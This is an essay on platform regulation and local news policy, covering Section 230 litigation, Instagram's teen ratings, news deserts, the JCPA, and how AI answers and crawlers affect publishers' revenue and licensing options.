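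In April, the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously let the state sue Meta over claims that it designed Instagram to addict children. It was the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 bars such a case, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the court had severely limited the law in Massachusetts, or perhaps eliminated it.

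These results do not show that judges and juries can keep design apart from content. The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers focused on infinite scroll and autoplay, but the defendants objected throughout the five-week trial that questions were moving into content. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta later argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's posts, not to its platform. The argument has some merit, since few people would scroll for hours through a feed that bored them.

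In August, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform generally cannot appeal at once when a judge denies it Section 230 protection, which makes drawing the line in the wrong place more harmful. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services of all sizes will find it harder to end suits over users' speech early. Macpherson and Wilsmann value Section 230 partly because it cuts short suits that have little chance of success. If a plaintiff can keep a weak claim about a post alive for years by calling it a design claim, a small forum may delete the post to avoid the legal expense.

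The First Amendment is a separate obstacle, which the Massachusetts court left for later. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that platforms exercise protected editorial judgement when they organise and prioritise posts. In *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?* (Lawfare, 2025), Bambauer argues that rules against "addictive" design therefore probably violate the First Amendment, partly because users have a right to receive what a feed offers. Much of her argument concerns recommendation algorithms, which Macpherson and Wilsmann already leave out. An essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) challenges their best example, infinite scroll. It concedes that infinite scroll conveys no message but argues that the Constitution also protects choices about how to publish, such as a magazine's choice between a thick monthly issue and a thin weekly one.

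Macpherson and Wilsmann propose rules that apply to everyone and don't depend on subject matter. A law could ban manipulative interfaces, make the safest settings the default and require reasonable care with any feature meant to increase use. They prefer this approach to the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would impose a duty of care over harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. Critics fear that the bill would lead to age checks and the removal of material that somebody considers unsafe for children. A content-neutral rule has a better chance in court, but Bambauer points out that the government would still have to prove that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it.

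Macpherson and Wilsmann call the research on social media and young people's mental health "mixed at best". They cite a National Academies review which concluded that social media may not change adolescent health across the population but can displace sleep, exercise and study. A jury can find that an app harmed one woman without establishing how it affects millions of users, so lost sleep may be a firmer basis for a law than a mental health crisis.

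Bambauer also sees a conflict between limiting engagement and promoting competition. When Meta gave several thousand users a chronological feed as an experiment, they used its apps less and spent much more time on TikTok and YouTube. She concludes that new platforms win users through engaging feeds, and that restricting those feeds would protect the incumbents. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict recommendations, but less serious for the primer, because platforms could still compete to recommend the best videos if autoplay were banned on all of them.

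### Instagram's "PG-13" accounts

Companies can also offer protections voluntarily, often to discourage legislation. In October 2025, Instagram announced that it would use PG-13 film ratings to guide what it showed teenagers. Macpherson responded in Public Knowledge's *Instagram's Borrowed Credibility*. As a former marketing executive, she recognised this as "borrowed equity", in which one brand uses another's reputation.

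She contrasted Instagram's system with that of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which relies on a panel of parents from outside the film industry, explains its ratings and lets film-makers appeal. Instagram had not published its criteria and did not allow appeals, and Meta, which profits from the posts, would judge them itself. Meta planned to ask parents about posts that teenagers had already seen, so it would not learn what the filter had hidden. Macpherson also noted that Meta had previously restricted LGBTQ-related hashtags in search.

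The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a panel can watch a film but could never review every Instagram post. Meta could still publish its criteria and allow appeals at that scale, as the primer recommends for platforms generally. Macpherson mainly objected that the plan left parents to supervise a product that Meta should have made safe by default.

She was right about the branding. The MPA disowned the comparison within hours, and in March 2026 it reached an agreement with Meta that limits the company's use of the term. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) was revised after the agreement and now states that the MPA neither worked on the settings nor endorses them, but the more accurate name does not give anyone a right of appeal.

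### Who would enforce the rules?

Macpherson and Wilsmann want Congress to create an expert digital regulator because they think courts and general-purpose agencies cannot keep up with the technology. It would promote competition, require interoperability, protect privacy and give researchers access to data. It could also enforce clear terms of service and due process. They point out that the United States has often created or renewed regulators when communications technology changed, and that those regulators promoted educational programming and local media without dictating opinions.

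An agency with this much power over platforms could also pressure them for political reasons. Public Knowledge can hardly dismiss this danger, because it has complained about the Federal Communications Commission's conduct since 2025. The FCC is also an expert agency with a duty to serve the public interest.

The risk depends on what the agency is doing. An official who checks whether two messaging services can connect has little reason to read the messages. But the primer would also let the agency define duties of care and codes of conduct "in regard to content moderation", which brings back the judgements about speech that the rest of the primer is meant to avoid. Even neutral powers can be abused. For example, an agency could open a privacy investigation into a platform because its users annoy the president.

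Macpherson and Wilsmann offer a partial answer by stressing that the Constitution limits what government may do about speech. They also expect competition to leave users with alternatives if one platform gives in to government pressure. But a court may take years to stop an abusive investigation, and a company may change its moderation to end the investigation sooner. The primer has no plan to protect the agency from the White House. Congress could reduce the danger by confining the regulator to interoperability, privacy and data access, and leaving disputes over broken promises to users and the courts.

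## How can local news be paid for when AI systems answer readers' questions?

Someone has to report on council meetings, whatever courts and Congress decide about platforms. Local newspapers used to pay for that work with advertising and subscriptions, but many have closed. In *Go Local!*, Macpherson argues that rebuilding local news is also a way to fight disinformation. AI systems have made rebuilding harder because they can use a newspaper's reporting to answer a question without sending the reader to the newspaper.

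### Why news deserts matter

A news desert is a community with little access to credible local news. Macpherson's figures come from a 2022 Northwestern University report, which found that the United States had lost 2,500 newspapers since 2005, more than a quarter of the total, and projected that the loss would reach a third by 2025. Northwestern's 2025 report put the actual loss at almost 40 percent and counted 213 counties with no local news source.

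Communities that lose their papers tend to be poorer and older. Residents get what local news they can from social media, where, Macpherson argues, national culture wars and falsehoods take the place of local reporting. She cites the Democracy Fund, a foundation whose review of academic studies found that people with strong local news are more likely to vote and run for office, and that their communities have less corruption and lower borrowing costs. Waldman (2026), in *Community News Is the Key*, gives a similar list but says only that the collapse of newspapers is "associated with" these problems. That caution is justified, because a town's loss of people and businesses could both close its newspaper and reduce voting.

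There is less evidence about disinformation itself. Macpherson writes that communities with credible local news are less likely to fall for it, but she cites no study that tests this. Her indirect evidence is the public's trust in local news, which tends to be higher among people who have had contact with a local news organisation, for example by meeting a reporter.

### Public money without political control

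Macpherson argues that the American government has always been involved in news, in response to people who think it should stay out. In 1789, Congress required its bills and votes to be published in at least three newspapers, and early postal subsidies helped papers reach their readers. Broadcasters later received licences on condition that they served the public interest. Until 2017, each station also had to keep a main studio in or near its community. She cites a study in which American public funding for news was $3.16 per person a year, compared with $110.73 in Norway.

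She also describes a 1984 law that only partly worked. It let local authorities make cable companies reserve channels for public, educational and government programmes. New York got lively local coverage, but elsewhere producers often had a channel but no money to make programmes for it. Cable companies could also move the channels around so that viewers lost track of them.

Macpherson wants public support to protect editorial independence and to meet a community's needs, whether or not this saves its existing newspaper company. A "ghost newspaper" with no local reporters can still earn money from legal notices. Protecting independence can conflict with meeting a community's needs. An eligibility test that ignores content may reward partisan sites that pose as local papers, while a stricter one may require officials to decide what counts as journalism. As a compromise, the Local Journalism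 Sustainability Act, which Public Knowledge supported, required outlets to publish mainly original material and employ at least one journalist who lived in the community to qualify.

That bill would have given tax credits to people who subscribed or donated, small businesses that advertised and newsrooms that employed reporters. Residents and advertisers would have chosen which outlets to support, though a credit for subscribers does little in a town with no newspaper. Macpherson also points to several state and city programmes:

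- New Jersey's Civic Information Consortium, which works with six universities, gave out more than $6 million in three years.
- California put $25 million into fellowships that place early-career reporters in newsrooms, with a focus on underserved areas.
- New York City told its agencies in 2019 to spend half of their print and digital advertising budgets with community and ethnic media. This needs no new money, but a mayor could use it to punish a critical paper, so Macpherson wants safeguards.

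Public Knowledge's Superfund would charge platforms a fee. Philanthropy also helps, but most of it goes to large national organisations. After hearing about Macpherson's project, one person she interviewed suggested that her funder give next to the well-known *Texas Tribune*. Macpherson doubted that Congress would increase funding for public broadcasting, because many conservatives distrust it. In July 2025, Congress cancelled the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's federal funding.

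### The fight over the JCPA

Publishers have lobbied for a different remedy, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA). Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing on a price, but the bill would let news publishers bargain jointly with dominant platforms over payment for crawling, indexing or displaying their articles. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose one side's offer without changing it.

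Public Knowledge's *Is the JCPA Coming Back?* sets out the organisation's objections to the 2024 text. Courts might read the bill as giving publishers control over links, a right no copyright owner has ever had. Platforms might also moderate less, for fear that publishers would accuse them of discriminating against their views. Public Knowledge expects most of the money to go to big companies. The limit of 1,500 employees would exclude only three newspapers and no broadcasters, so even Sinclair, with about 13,000 employees, could join the talks. The bill would also exclude outlets that earn less than $100,000 a year.

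The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' main trade group, argues the opposite in *Myth vs. Fact*. It says a local paper may already block Google's crawler but can't realistically do so, because it depends on Google's users, while Google can do without any single newspaper. The Alliance argues that Google and Meta have used this power to push the price of news below a competitive level, and that joint bargaining would raise it. It adds that links would stay free and copyright law would not change.

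The bargaining argument is strong, and Public Knowledge agrees that Google is a monopolist. But the Alliance's claim that the bill benefits small and local publishers "exclusively" is not credible, because Sinclair also qualifies. The dispute about links is partly about wording. A search engine has to crawl a page before it can usefully show it to anyone, so a fee for crawling would work much like a fee for linking.

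Both sides cite Canada, which passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million, which the News/Media Alliance counts as a success. Public Knowledge notes that this was less than half the original estimate. Meta blocked news instead, and publishers lost traffic and revenue. Such a law can apparently raise money only from companies that are unwilling to drop news. AI companies may find news harder to drop, because their products need current information.

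Google and Meta, which would have to pay under the JCPA, donate to Public Knowledge. But groups that represent small online publishers and the Black press oppose the bill too.

### How AI answers cost publishers twice

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the school board voted to close a school. If the model finished training last year, the vote isn't in its training data. Retrieval-augmented generation lets the system fetch current documents, such as that morning's story in the local newspaper, and use them to write its answer. The newspaper has paid a reporter to attend the meeting and a hosting company to deliver the page to the bot, but it can't show the resident an advertisement or sell them a subscription unless they click through.

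Few people click through to a website when Google shows an AI summary. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to Google pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Pew did not assign the summaries at random, so part of the gap may come from the kind of question that gets a summary. Someone who wants a date or a definition, for example, may never have intended to read an article.

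The effect across all searches was smaller. Public Knowledge reported in 2025 that AI summaries appeared on about 20 percent of searches. If summaries halve the clicks from those searches, total clicks fall by roughly 10 percent. Digital Content Next, a publishers' group, found that Google referrals to 19 of its members fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks, and by a median of 7 percent for news brands. Google said its total clicks to websites were stable.

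Serving the bots also costs publishers money. TollBit, which sells publishers tools to charge crawlers, reported that AI traffic to its customers' sites grew by 87 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Traffic from bots that fetched pages for live answers overtook traffic from those that gathered training data. AI apps supplied only 0.04 percent of outside referrals. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about bots, and its customers are not a random sample, so these figures are better evidence of a trend than of its size.

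Publishers can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, but some AI companies ignore it. Google uses the same crawler for search and for its AI summaries, so a newspaper that blocks it to stay out of the summaries also disappears from search results. In 2025, the judge in the government's antitrust case over Google search declined to order a separate opt-out, which disappointed Public Knowledge.

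### Is training on news fair use?

Public Knowledge still thinks that AI companies may generally train on news without permission under fair use, the US copyright doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of protected works. It compares training to reading and learning, and points out that journalists also need fair use to reproduce documents or quote other people's work. It does not defend piracy, or models that memorise articles and repeat them. It accepts that publishers face real economic harm, and warns AI companies that they will suffer if they ruin the newsrooms they depend on.

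Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books used to train the chatbot Claude. The judge held that the training was highly transformative and a fair use, but that fair use did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

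In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also ruled for the AI company, but largely because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. He thought a flood of competing AI work could make training unlawful in many other cases. Public Knowledge accurately describes the two decisions as finding training to be fair use on the facts before the courts, but it plays down the second judge's warning. A newspaper with good evidence that AI products replace its articles might succeed where the authors failed.

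*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the question was still unsettled in late November 2026. More than a dozen news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over training and live answers, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*. Live answers probably matter more to a local paper, because a model gains little from training on one council report, while a chatbot that fetches the report today can replace a visit to the paper's site. A ruling that training is fair use would not settle whether a company may fetch articles to answer readers' questions.

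### Signals, cooperatives and named crawlers

Public Knowledge proposed several compromises in 2025 and said all of them needed more study. The simplest is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of how AI companies may use a page. For example, a publisher could allow search but refuse training. Signals are cheap and leave pages open to human readers, but companies can ignore them, as they can robots.txt, unless the law requires them to comply.

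Data cooperatives would let small publishers pool their articles and negotiate with AI companies as a group. This would save both sides time, but it might not raise the price much. Members who agreed on a price could violate the antitrust law that the JCPA would suspend, and AI companies have little reason to pay for any articles they can lawfully use for free.

Public Knowledge also suggested that the law require each crawler to carry a unique identifier. It preferred this to commercial services that block crawlers, because blocking makes the web less open and gives power to the companies that do it. Publishers now support a similar idea. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act reached the House in July 2026, and AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that the News/Media Alliance wrote it. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a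 Senate version in November, with support from 131 organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*.

*Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Stan, 2026) describes a House bill that would ban the use of bots likely to damage or burden a website if they do not first disclose their identity and the intended use of the content, such as search, training or retrieval. The bill would also ban disguising a bot as a human for use with generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation.

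The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes a related New York bill. EFF and other civil society groups wrote that it would end anonymous automated access to the web and let media outlets unmask crawlers without showing any misconduct. Researchers who study a website may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) is narrower, but it also covers burdens on a site's "commercial operation". A publisher could argue that any bot that reduces its readership is such a burden.

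Identifying crawlers would not bring in money by itself. A company could also honestly declare that one crawler serves both search and AI, leaving the newspaper with the same bad choice as before. Public Knowledge's more direct answer to this problem is to make Google, Apple and Microsoft use separate crawlers for search and AI.

### One small paper under three systems

Extended collective licensing is Public Knowledge's most ambitious option. One body would license all works of a given type, including those of publishers that never joined it, except works whose owners opted out. It would negotiate prices with AI companies, and the government would supervise the system.

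Consider an invented weekly newspaper, ten years old, with four employees and $300,000 in annual revenue.

| | Private deal | JCPA | Extended collective licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bargains? | The owner, alone. | A group of publishers that the paper has joined. | A licensing body for all news publishers. |
| Does the paper take part? | Only if an AI company wants its articles enough to negotiate. | Yes, because it meets the limits on age, revenue and staff. | Yes, unless the owner opts out. |
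| What if the company refuses to pay? | The paper gets nothing. | An arbitrator chooses an offer, if the bill covers that company and its use of news for AI. | The paper gets nothing, unless it can win in court. |

Most papers like this one have no private deal with an AI company. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years, but according to a consultant in Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, it seems to sign about one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Stanford's Mark Lemley says in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that training licences go largely to high-profile news sources or to companies with huge collections. The RSL Collective wants to license publishers' work, and its representative says in WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) that most publishers earn "effectively zero"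 from AI. He has an interest in saying so because he is recruiting members, but his claim is consistent with the other accounts.

A collective system would include the weekly, but its share would depend on how the group divided the money. Suppose AI companies paid $100 million a year to 5,000 publishers. Equal shares would give each publisher $20,000, which might pay for a part-time reporter. If the group instead paid by use, and the weekly published one in every 50,000 articles that AI systems fetched, it would get $2,000.

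The Danish publishers' collective represents 99 percent of the country's news industry and has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines, according to its chief executive, Ronde (2025). In 2024, the government extended the collective's authority to text and data mining by AI companies. Danish publishers also have additional legal rights over their articles. In 2022, the US Copyright Office advised against creating such rights, and Public Knowledge agreed. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that Britain's voluntary licensing scheme opened to small publishers in March 2026.

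Under Public Knowledge's licensing proposal, AI companies would join voluntarily and be protected from lawsuits in return. They would value that protection only while they feared losing in court. If the Supreme Court ruled that training is fair use, they would have little reason to pay for a training licence, though they might still pay to use news in live answers or to get articles behind a paywall. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that a licence limited to copying for training would still leave companies liable when a model repeats an article word for word.

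### Should AI companies have to pay?

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), by a co-author of an Open Markets Institute report, calls for government action now, because today's prices and deal terms will be hard to change once they become normal. Pachal (2026) gives some support to that worry in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, writing that AI companies have begun to buy content but publishers cannot influence the price. Data brokers have meanwhile built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content, and newsrooms receive very little of that money.

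The News/Media Alliance wants joint bargaining with arbitration in the United States, but MediaPost quotes it calling voluntary licensing the "cornerstone of copyright policy" in response to a British proposal.

Public Knowledge worries that if all AI developers had to pay for licences, OpenAI and Google could buy them but a university laboratory or a new company might not be able to. The richest AI companies would also probably choose the largest publishers as partners. Public Knowledge therefore wants any new system to protect researchers, libraries, nonprofits and open-source developers. The EU lets research organisations mine works even when the owner has opted out, but many are deterred by the legal risk because they are unsure whether the rule covers them.

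This objection is strongest for training, which uses millions of documents whose owners a small developer could never contact individually. It is weaker for live answers, where a commercial service chooses particular articles and uses them to give readers an answer in place of a visit to the publisher's site. Congress could leave training alone and charge only large services for live answers, much as the Superfund proposal set minimum sizes for platforms. This would protect most of the openness that Public Knowledge values and send money to publishers whose current reporting AI companies use.

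Even a generous licence would pay little for reporting that few people ask about. Hardly anyone outside a small town will ask a chatbot about its zoning board, and a town without a newspaper has nothing to license. The grants and fellowships in *Go Local!* could pay for a reporter there, however the courts rule on fair use.
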